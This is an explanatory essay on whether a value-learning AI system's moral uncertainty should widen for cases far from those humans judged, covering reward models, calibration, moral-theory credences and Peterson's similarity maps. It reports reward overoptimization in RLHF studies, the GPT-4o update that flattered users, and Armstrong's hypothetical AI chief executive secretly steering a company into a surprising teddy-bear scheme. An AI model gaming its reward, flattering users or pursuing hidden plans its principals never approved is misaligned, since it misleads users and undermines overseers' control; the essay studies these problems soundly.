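# Should an AI system's moral uncertainty grow as cases move away from those humans have judged?

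## What value-learning systems learn from human judgments

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers what is good or permitted from human judgments, choices or ratings, rather than from rules its designers wrote. People judge particular cases, the system fits a function to their verdicts, and the function then rates cases that nobody has judged. Both statistics and moral philosophy bear on whether the system should become less sure of its ratings as cases grow less like the ones people judged.

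The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use to shape how their models answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. A language model first imitates good human-written answers. A second model then learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer, and finally the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers of the most capable systems still pay for such comparisons, but now combine them with other methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both workers who help through "preference selection" and training towards the values in a written constitution.

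### From pairs of answers to a score

The second model in that pipeline, the reward model, is trained on human comparisons to score an answer or action. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The question, the two answers and the user's preference make up one judged case. A moral case can have the same form, with two replies to someone who asks whether to report a friend for theft.

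To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

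P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose A about 73 times in 100. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average penalty over many thousands of pairs.

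The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not measure an amount of goodness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and does not suppose that human values are single numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that people give their verdicts under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

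### How much evidence stands behind 0.73

A model can predict 0.73 because its training data held a thousand similar comparisons and people chose the answer like A in 731 of them. But a neural network returns a score for any text, so it can also predict 0.73 when the data held nothing similar. The output doesn't indicate which case applies.

Bayesian statistics has a standard way to keep them apart. A learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs before it sees the evidence, and updates it to a posterior, which describes what it should believe afterwards. For example, a learner might estimate the share of people who would prefer A to B, starting with a prior that treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a thousand comparisons with 731 for A, the posterior has a mean of 0.73 and a 95% range from about 0.70 to 0.76. After nine comparisons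 with seven for A, the mean is again 0.73, but the 95% range runs from 0.44 to 0.93, so the learner cannot rule out that most people prefer B. With no comparisons, the posterior is the same as the prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a 95% range from 0.025 to 0.975.

An ordinary reward model outputs something like the mean of the plausible scores and discards the range. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, identifies this as a gap in the standard approach because it ignores epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen only a limited number of human judgments. Some reward models give a range as well as a score. Far from the data, the right width for that range depends heavily on the prior, since there is little else to go on.

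### Distribution shift and calibration

Thin evidence matters most when a system handles cases unlike its training data. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it handles in use, and "out-of-distribution" for a case outside the training range. Good performance on held-out data from the old distribution does not guarantee good performance on the new one.

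For moral questions, the shift may be large even in everyday use. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the contents of three preference datasets by the human values they express and found that wisdom and knowledge, and information seeking, dominated. This is only weak evidence because the paper counted values rather than moral situations, but it suggests that much of what reward models learn about human judgment comes from people choosing the more informative of two answers.

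Researchers usually check whether a system's confidence can be trusted by measuring its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 75% of the predictions it makes with 75% confidence are right. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The following example uses an invented system that predicts which of two actions people will judge better, in 100 familiar cases and 100 unfamiliar ones.

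| Average confidence in bin | Predictions per 100 cases | Right, familiar | Gap | Right, unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 (0.55) | 0.00 | 20 (0.50) | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 28 (0.70) | 0.05 | 22 (0.55) | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 18 (0.90) | 0.05 | 12 (0.60) | 0.35 |

On the familiar cases, the error is 0.4 × 0.00 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, which is very good. On the unfamiliar cases, the same sum gives 0.17. If one in every twenty test cases is unfamiliar, the overall error is 0.037, and the system still looks well calibrated. A single calibration figure averages over all the cases in the test, and unfamiliar cases are by nature rare in tests, so their larger error has little effect on it.

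A useless system can also easily get a low calibration error. If a system answered 0.5 to every comparison, and the tester shuffled the order of the two answers in each one, its error would be about zero. Measuring calibration also requires a record of which predictions were right. For moral cases, that record is usually what people said when asked, and nobody has asked them about the strangest cases.

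### Training against the score

RLHF training itself produces cases unlike those people have judged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model produces answers that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons, and the reward model scores those too.

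A small average error gives little protection when a system optimizes for a score. Suppose the score is almost exactly right for 999 of 1,000 candidate answers and far too high for the last one. Its average error is tiny, but a system that picks the top-scoring candidate will pick the last one. Liu and colleagues make the general point that the error that matters is the one at the answer optimization selects, and optimization can concentrate on the region where the score is wrong. This leads to reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps improving while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse.

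In their classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human labels were too expensive. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

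One of their two methods of optimization was best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Here the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's choice of answers has moved from where it started. The curve climbs until d reaches α/2β, and by α/β all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000 and then found that it held up at 60,000.

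Gao and colleagues show that if the gold score were normally distributed and the proxy equalled it plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Errors that grow outside the range of the comparisons are a plausible cause, but the experiment does not isolate them, and d measures how far the system's behaviour as a whole has moved, not how strange any one answer is.

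Newer training methods show the same pattern. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions using a weaker AI judge that checked answers against written criteria. That judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In another medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the coverage of the answers by five points but lowered their appropriateness by twenty-eight.

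Decline is not inevitable, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reward whose probabilities stayed fairly accurate while the model under training changed its answers. Over 25,600 samples, its expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. This check was possible because the tasks had an answer key, which most moral questions lack.

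A reward can also fail in familiar cases. In April 2025 an update made the GPT-4o model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks that a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Such ratings were plentiful, so a system that grew uncertain only where human judgments ran out would have had no reason to doubt them, even though they were misleading.

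### The teddy bears

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case well outside anything people have judged. A company trains an AI on examples of good and bad executive decisions so that it can act as chief executive and maximise the value of the company's stock. The AI turns the company over to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as personal assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. As the AI planned from the start, the public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen well, and manage their online accounts so skilfully that the owners grow more popular.

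Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. His own reaction is that he would need to think more and know more, especially about whether the bears can suffer and what they want. He separates two surprises in the case. The first is that the AI has stopped raising the share price and found another way to benefit shareholders, which is odd, but one can still weigh the value of the bears against the lost stock value. The second raises the separate question of whether it is moral to make the bears at all. People compare the bears to pets, servants, or other uses of human tissue, and whichever comparison comes to mind first may decide their verdict.

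A reward model that learned from people's comparisons of ordinary business decisions might score the teddy bear plan at 1.2 and carrying on with the old business at 0.2. The formula then returns 0.73, just as it would for two refund policies with the same scores that raters had compared a thousand times in slightly different versions. An AI searching for high scores has no reason to treat the two figures differently.

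Under the widening rule, a value-learning system's moral uncertainty should grow with distance from judged cases. The system might keep 0.73 as its best guess about the bears, but it would have to attach a much wider range to that guess than to the one about refunds. The rule may be sensible, but as it stands it is too loose to build or test. It does not specify the kind of uncertainty. A thousand new verdicts on the bears might settle the question or might show only that people are split, and Armstrong suspects that human values are not yet fully defined for such cases. The rule also does not specify how to measure distance. The bears are close to pets in what they do for their owners but far from pets in how the company makes them. Finally, it is unclear what the AI should do when its range is wide, since asking the shareholders first would spoil the surprise and dropping the plan would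 mean they don't get the bears.

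## Four kinds of moral uncertainty a system can have

An AI system can be unsure about the teddy bear plan in four ways. It may not know what people would say about the plan if asked. It may know that people would disagree with each other. It may divide its belief among ethical theories that give different answers. Or people may not have formed a view yet, so there is nothing for the system to find out. The widening rule might hold for some of these and fail for others.

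Three more cases help distinguish them. Suppose the same system must rate an ordinary broken promise, a policy for choosing which of two patients gets a donated kidney, and a plan to kill settlers on another planet for sport. Promises and scarce organs are familiar subjects, so raters have probably judged cases close to both. Few raters, if any, have judged murders on other planets. Yet the murder plan is easy to judge, while the kidney policy is hard because people weigh age, waiting time and expected benefit differently.

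### Missing evidence and real disagreement

Researchers who study prediction usually divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty from variation in the outcomes. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give each answer a probability of 50%, as with the coin. A dictionary would settle what the word means, but no amount of data about a fair coin would help predict the next toss.

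In moral judgment, not knowing what people would say is epistemic uncertainty, and judge disagreement plays the part of the coin. For a yes-or-no verdict, a standard formula separates them. Let p be the share of people who would approve of an action, and suppose the system has to predict the verdict of one person chosen at random. The variance of that verdict is

Var(verdict) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

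where E is the average over the values of p that the system considers possible. The term E[p(1 − p)] measures how much the system expects judges to disagree, and Var(p) measures how little it knows about p. If it has learned from many verdicts that people split evenly on a kidney policy, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.25 + 0. If it knows nothing about the bears and treats every value of p as equally likely, the two terms are about 0.17 and 0.08. The total is 0.25 both times, and the best guess is 0.5 both times. But a thousand new verdicts could change the prediction about the bears a great deal, and they would leave the kidney prediction roughly where it was.

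The line between the types depends on what the system can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the description of each case can make outcomes that had looked random predictable. If a system knew each judge's age and religion, it might predict who would approve of the kidney policy, even though the judges would still disagree with each other.

How much new evidence reduces uncertainty also depends on where it comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two regions. In region 0, each label is a fair coin toss. In region 1, the labels are either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. After a million labels from region 0, a system still gives each answer in region 1 a probability of 50%, while a single label from region 1 settles the matter. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more data from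 the usual source can remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. Doubt about the bears probably belongs mostly to the second group, since verdicts on refund policies reveal little about semi-sentient toys. If the usual source does include region 1, but only once in 10,000 cases, Young's bounds imply that the system needs on the order of 10,000 labels before it learns much about region 1.

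A system can try to measure the two types separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several models and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of several human annotations. In practice the measures overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, reports that aleatoric measures detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones. *Position* (2026), a separate paper, cites three studies in which the aleatoric measures did better. This makes it harder to apply the widening rule by tracking a number labelled "epistemic".

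Part of the trouble may be the vocabulary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two concepts. Moral questions make this worse, because neither term easily covers belief divided among ethical theories or the absence of a settled human view.

### Reward models that predict a variance

Some reward models output a mean score and a variance for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed such a design to deal with hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose reward model is trained on users' choices without data on their incomes. Most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, but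 a minority badly needs that information.

Their model treats the score of answer A as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², as if each draw were a different judge. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A. If the variances add up to 4, the prediction falls to 69%.

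The variance does pick up conflicting judgments. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge valued an option below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss decided whether a judge valued it at twice its number or at zero. The model learned high variances only for the options from 0.8 upwards. Using real comparisons of chatbot answers, they also estimated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on judgments of helpfulness and 0.77 for one trained on judgments of harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two sets without labelling which was which.

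It need not pick up unfamiliarity. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data, and that the variance can remain even with infinite data. The training penalty shows why it may also fail to rise where data is missing. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Leaving out a constant, their main penalty for a rating R is

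½ ln v + (R − μ)² / 2v

where μ is the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. Over many ratings of similar answers, the average penalty is lowest when v equals the average squared gap between the ratings and μ. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the best prediction is μ = 3 and v = 4. If they all give it 3, v shrinks towards zero.

When an answer is unlike any that people have rated, the penalty includes no rating that would push v up or down. The network computes v from whatever features the new answer shares with rated ones. So v may be small if the network represents the bears as similar to a pet product on which raters agreed, or large if it represents them as similar to research on human embryos.

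Lou and colleagues found larger variances on out-of-distribution inputs. The inputs they list are three multiplication problems, such as 233 × 6124, each followed by the correct answer. Judges have little reason to disagree about a correct answer, so the variance probably reflected unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. Three multiplication problems are weak evidence that variance would also reflect unfamiliarity on a strange moral question.

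Lou and colleagues also show that a different penalty changes what the variance means. If the model draws a score at random from its own distribution, with mean μ and variance v, and the penalty is the squared gap between that score and the rating R, then the average penalty is (R − μ)² + v. Training therefore always lowers v, however much the ratings vary. They conclude that a variance trained this way indicates the model's familiarity with an input more than the spread of human preferences. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they instead train three such models and measure how much their scores differ.

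Variances learned only from comparisons also lack a fixed scale. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a variance of 4 is neither large nor small in itself. To fix the scale, they label each answer as above or below a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and half of the judges place answer A above the high bar and half place answer B above it. If 84% place A above the low bar and only 69% place B above it, both answers have a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 2 for B. In the experiments, other AI models supplied these labels, so the results do not show how well human verdicts would work.

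Even a correct variance leaves out who disagrees with whom. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that variance merges all the judges at each case and so does not show whether the same people dissent repeatedly.

### Credence divided among ethical theories

A system might know exactly how people would vote on a kidney policy and still be unsure which policy is right. Philosophers describe this state with credences, or degrees of belief, in several ethical theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on such credences in small grid worlds. In one of them, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Under a utilitarian theory, which adds up all the harm, diverting it scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a deontological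 theory, which judges actions by rules and counts only harm that the agent causes, the scores are −1 and 0.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each score by the credence in its theory and add the results. If the credence in utilitarianism is c, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −cX, so the agent should divert it whenever c is greater than 1/X. With ten people on the track, a credence above 10% is enough. But this assumes that both theories measure wrongness in the same units, which Ecoffet and Lehman doubt.

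Ecoffet and Lehman therefore let the theories vote. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes and learns to vote strategically, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Variance voting instead rescales each theory's scores by how much they typically vary across the situations the agent meets. This method took the number of people into account and could find compromises. However, adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose often changed the agent's choice between the other two options.

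In all these methods the credences are fixed, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the designer or a survey could supply them. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism has that same credence in the case of the broken promise and in the case of the bears. Only the degree of conflict between the theories changes. If both theories condemn an action, the agent can be sure that it is wrong without knowing which theory is true. Dividing credence between theories also differs from holding more than one value. *Value uncertainty* describes someone who cares about both welfare and rights and is not unsure about either. Weights on those two values would express how much each one matters, not how likely it is to be correct.

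Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, reject fixed credences. They take an initial credence to stand for the share of people who support a theory, and then adjust it for each action:

c_x(t) = α · g(x, t) · c(t)

Here c(t) is the initial credence in theory t, g(x, t) measures how suitable the theory is for judging action x in this context, with values above 0 and up to 1, and α rescales the results to add up to 1. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. The small robot cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so g is 0.1 for the utilitarian judgment about the insulin and 1 for the deontological one. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which α rescales to credences of about 0.13 and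 0.87.

The adjustment has left the robot less divided than before. Novelty can also make a system less divided, or more so, depending on its starting credences. Szabo and Modgil argue that rule-based theories should lose credence in novel situations, because a rule that bans vehicles from a park, for example, was not written with ambulances in mind. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in a rival theory and 0.4 in deontology. If novelty multiplies deontology's credence by 0.1, the two credences become 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling to sum to 1, and the system is surer than it was. If deontology had started at 0.9, the result would be close to an even split.

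Strange cases also tend to have unpredictable consequences, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism. If the credences in both theories are multiplied by 0.1, rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. The formula therefore cannot represent doubt about every theory at once, which a system might need in cases far from those humans have judged.

Adjusting credences separately for each action can also favor an action that both theories rank lower. In another version of the example, both theories prefer saving the insulin, by scores of 1 to 0 and 4 to 3, yet the weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The result is still strange for a method meant to respect people's moral views, though Szabo and Modgil do not claim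 that agents ought to adjust their credences this way.

### Cases on which people have no settled view

Stuart Armstrong suggests that humans also have a training distribution, made up of the real and imagined situations about which they have firm or vague preferences. He calls cases outside it "morally underdefined". People judge these cases by analogy, and Armstrong thinks the resulting verdicts seldom lead to disaster.

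Extending values to cases like these is called value extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong compares it with what happens to scientific concepts when theories change. An old concept sometimes has one natural successor, but temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of heat. Armstrong sees the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful moral extrapolation. But he denies that there is a true essence of human value that would make one extension correct in every case. People have pieces of values that they formed in particular environments and that can contradict each other.

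An underdefined case differs from an underdetermined one. The interview describes an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it is then shown an unsmiling face with the word "happy", the case is underdetermined, because the training data fits both a rule about faces and a rule about words. The designers know which rule they meant, and one more labelled example would settle it. The case of the bears is underdefined because the designers themselves may have no answer.

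Armstrong's favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution had not settled what a president could do about states that seceded. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it, whereas Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. A system that had read every earlier legal opinion could have listed both ways of extending the precedents, but it could not have found a decision between them, because nobody had made one.

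Armstrong argues that choosing too early in such cases could be disastrous when the possible gain and the possible harm are both enormous. Copying human brains into computers might end death, but imperfect copies might have subtly different personalities, and people would want to think about that before accepting the trade. This is a point about stakes, and Armstrong grants that most of his examples, including the bears, are mild. His optimism about human extrapolation offers limited reassurance about changes as large as brain copying, because people's past record may not carry over to them.

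One reply is that a system could predict what people would conclude after learning more and thinking longer. *Value uncertainty* distinguishes this from what people value now, and says that the right process of reflection is hard to specify. If everyone who reflected carefully would reach the same verdict on the bears, the system could try to learn that verdict. If people's verdicts depended on which analogy they considered first, the system could at best learn that several verdicts were open.

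### Distance and the four cases

The table gives the conclusions that a well-informed system might reasonably reach about each case. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| | Broken promise (near, clear) | Kidney policy (near, contested) | Killing settlers (far, clear) | Teddy bears (far, contested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what people would say | Low | Low, given enough verdicts | Low | High |
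| Judge disagreement | Low | High | Low | Probably high, but hard to estimate |
| Conflict between ethical theories | Low | High | Low | High |
| Lack of a settled human view | Low | Low for people with firm views | Low | High |

A system should usually be less sure what people would say about a case that is far from those they have judged, because the judged cases are weaker evidence about it. The case of the settlers is an exception. Moving a murder to another planet gives people no new reason to approve of it, and a system that has learned how people judge killing for sport should expect them to condemn it. Distance should make the system less sure what people would say only when it leaves more than one verdict plausible.

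As a case gets farther from those humans have judged, the system should become more uncertain about how much judges would disagree, but it should not expect more disagreement merely because of the distance. People do not disagree more about a question because it was missing from a system's training data. In the variance formula, distance gives a reason to increase Var(p) but no general reason to increase E[p(1 − p)].

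For uncertainty about ethical theories, distance from the cases humans have judged matters when it makes theories that agree in ordinary life disagree. A theory that protects humans and one that protects any being able to suffer both condemn cruelty to a neighbour, but they may disagree about a bear made partly of human brain tissue. They agree about the settlers. In the kidney case, maximising benefit conflicts sharply with treating patients equally, even though the case is not distant.

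People are probably less likely to have settled views about a case the further it is from situations they have thought about. That distance may differ from the case's distance from those the system has seen judged. People have imagined murders on other planets in fiction for generations, so the settlers' case is close to situations people have thought about, even if no rater has ever seen one like it. The bears' case is probably far from both those situations and the judged cases. A system that measured distance only from its own training data could place the two cases equally far away, even though people have a firm view about the settlers and none yet about the bears.

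## What makes one moral case distant from another

To apply the widening rule, a system has to measure how far a new case is from the judged ones, and the result depends on which features it compares. The teddy bear plan is close to refund policies and product launches in subject matter, but it is closer to animal experiments in what it does to a creature that may be able to suffer. A system that compared cases by subject matter would keep a narrow range for the plan, even though the plan seemed to call for a wider one.

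### Peterson's map of moral cases

The philosopher Martin Peterson measures moral distance by asking people. *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morals"; Peterson, 2017) builds on Aristotle's maxim to treat like cases alike.

The method begins with paradigm cases, in which people have little doubt about what to do or why. One is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An engineer had warned that cold weather could make a seal leak, but he couldn't prove it. His superiors ignored him, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. When Peterson asked students at Texas A&M University which of five principles applied, 89.5% chose the precautionary principle, which requires reasonable measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats. The other four principles concern costs and benefits, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.

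People then rate how morally similar pairs of cases are. Peterson had 583 students compare ten cases in the ethics of technology, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair. On a scale from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (no similarity), the average ratings ranged from 0.9 to 4.8.

A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling turns these ratings into a map. It places each case as a point so that the distances between points match the ratings as closely as possible. Some error is unavoidable in two or three dimensions, and Peterson compares it to the distortion from flattening a globe.

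The last step divides the map into regions. Each region holds all the points closer to one principle's paradigm case than to any other's, which mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation. A new case falls under the principle whose region it lands in. If a principle has several paradigm cases, the regions can overlap, and Peterson holds that an action in the overlap may be both right and wrong to some degree.

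Peterson has also proposed this method for aligning AI systems with human values. The system would find the paradigm case most like its situation and apply that case's principle. The method is attractive because designers need not start by writing a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is.

This last step, however, discards the distances that the widening rule needs. Suppose one new case is 1 unit from the Challenger case and 2 units from the nearest fairness paradigm, while another is 11 and 12 units from those same paradigms. Both fall under the precautionary principle, and the method treats them alike. Its grey zones mark cases that lie between paradigms, so a case can be far from every paradigm and still fall outside the grey zones. A system that followed the widening rule would have to keep the distances of 1 and 11 and be less sure that any of the five principles fits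 the more distant case.

### Similar in what respect?

Critics doubt that the ratings measure any one thing. Shrader-Frechette, in *The Ethics of Technology*, a 2017 review of Peterson's book of the same name, asks in what respect the cases are supposed to be similar. One person may compare two cases by their fairness and another by how catastrophic the consequences could be. Both would call their ratings "similarity" but would be rating different things, so averaging the ratings would make little sense. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, another review of the book, repeats the question and lists many virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that could each be the answer. Lokhorst also points out that four or six principles would divide the map just as well as five.

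Shrader-Frechette also criticizes the case descriptions, which were only 100 to 200 words long. The one on greenhouse gases raised only sustainability issues, and most respondents chose the sustainability principle. If it had mentioned that the countries with the lowest emissions will suffer the most harm, more respondents might have chosen fairness. A case's place on the map therefore depends partly on who describes it, and an AI system that receives its cases as text would have the same problem.

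Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, responded with new data from 475 engineering ethics students. They chose ten cases, two for each principle, so that cases sharing a principle had little in common on the surface. The two autonomy cases, for example, were internet censorship in China and a Texas law that took away cities' power to regulate fracking. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 possible pairs and picked a principle for each case. One group picked principles first and the other rated similarity first. Verheyen and Peterson excluded students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to too little effort, which reduced the first group from 219 to 173 and the second from 256 to 219.

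The average ratings were very stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.99 in both groups. This measures how well the averages from two halves of a sample agree. On a three-dimensional map, the two cases for each principle were close together, even for the students who rated similarity before they had seen the principles. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated. Students also tended to choose the same principle for cases that were rated as similar. Verheyen and Peterson drew a second map from the choices of principle alone, and it closely resembled the first. In every case, the intended principle received the most votes, between 46% and 86%.

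Individual students agreed much less. The average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was 0.29 in the first group and 0.23 in the second, and only 9% of students chose the intended principle in all ten cases. Averaging explains how the group can be so stable when its members differ so much. If the ratings of two people correlate at r on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over n people as

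nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.29 and n = 173, the averages have a reliability of 0.99, so another 173 students like these would produce almost the same averages. This doesn't show that the students all used the same criterion. The averages could be just as stable if half of them compared the cases by fairness and half by the risk of catastrophe.

An analysis that stretches or shrinks each dimension of the shared map to fit each student is a better reply to the critics. No student's weight on any dimension was close to zero, which suggests that students differed in emphasis rather than using wholly unrelated standards. The map fitted less well for students who often chose unexpected principles. The critics seem wrong that the averages have no common structure, but partly right about individuals. A designer who used the average map would give everyone the same distances, although the bears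 might be close to familiar cases for one person and far from them for another.

The survey is least informative about long distances, which matter most to the widening rule. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, which removed every pair intended to be close, most of the 32 possible sets of ratings failed a test for more structure than shuffled ratings have. They conclude that the structure is "mostly local". People can tell that two cases are close, but the map does not reliably show which of two remote cases is further away. Peterson also accepts that a case very unlike all the paradigms might be a reason to revise the principles.

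### Distance inside a language model

Nobody can survey hundreds of students whenever an AI system has to handle a new case. Shrader-Frechette quotes Peterson's suggestion of "delegating this task to machines", and language models are an obvious way to do it. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and engineers often use the distance between two embeddings to measure how different the texts are.

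Text distance and moral distance can come apart in either direction. Consider these sentences:

- The surgeon took the woman's kidney for her brother after she agreed.
- The surgeon took the woman's kidney for her brother after she refused.

Eleven of the twelve words are the same, so a measure that counts the share of words that differ puts the sentences 0.08 apart. But one describes a gift and the other an assault. Now consider one wrong in two unfamiliar settings:

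- A quartermaster on Titan secretly sold heirlooms that crewmates had left with her.
- Deep under the Pacific, one archivist quietly traded away the family portraits his neighbours entrusted to him.

These two sentences share no words, so the same measure puts them at the maximum distance of 1. The cases they describe are morally nearly the same, since in both someone secretly sells property that other people left for safekeeping.

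Suppose people have judged the kidney donation and the theft on Titan. A system whose uncertainty grew with word distance would be almost as sure about the forced operation as about the donation, and would approve of both. It would be very unsure about the archivist and might needlessly ask people a question with an easy answer. Any method that applies what it has learned to similar cases would make the same mistakes with this measure. A good measure would put the forced operation far from the donation but close to other assaults that people have judged, so the system could confidently condemn it.

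Embeddings do better than word counts because they can place "sold" near "traded away". But they also reflect topic, setting and style, all of which help a language model predict text.

Older language models often missed small changes in wording that mattered morally. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They then had 374 people and four models rate the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On average, people rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him −2.94 and cutting it off to shave him 0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. In a scenario about a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners, changing that word to "rightfully" lowered people's average rating from 2.60 to −1.35,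 but GPT-4o-mini's only from 3.86 to 3.81.

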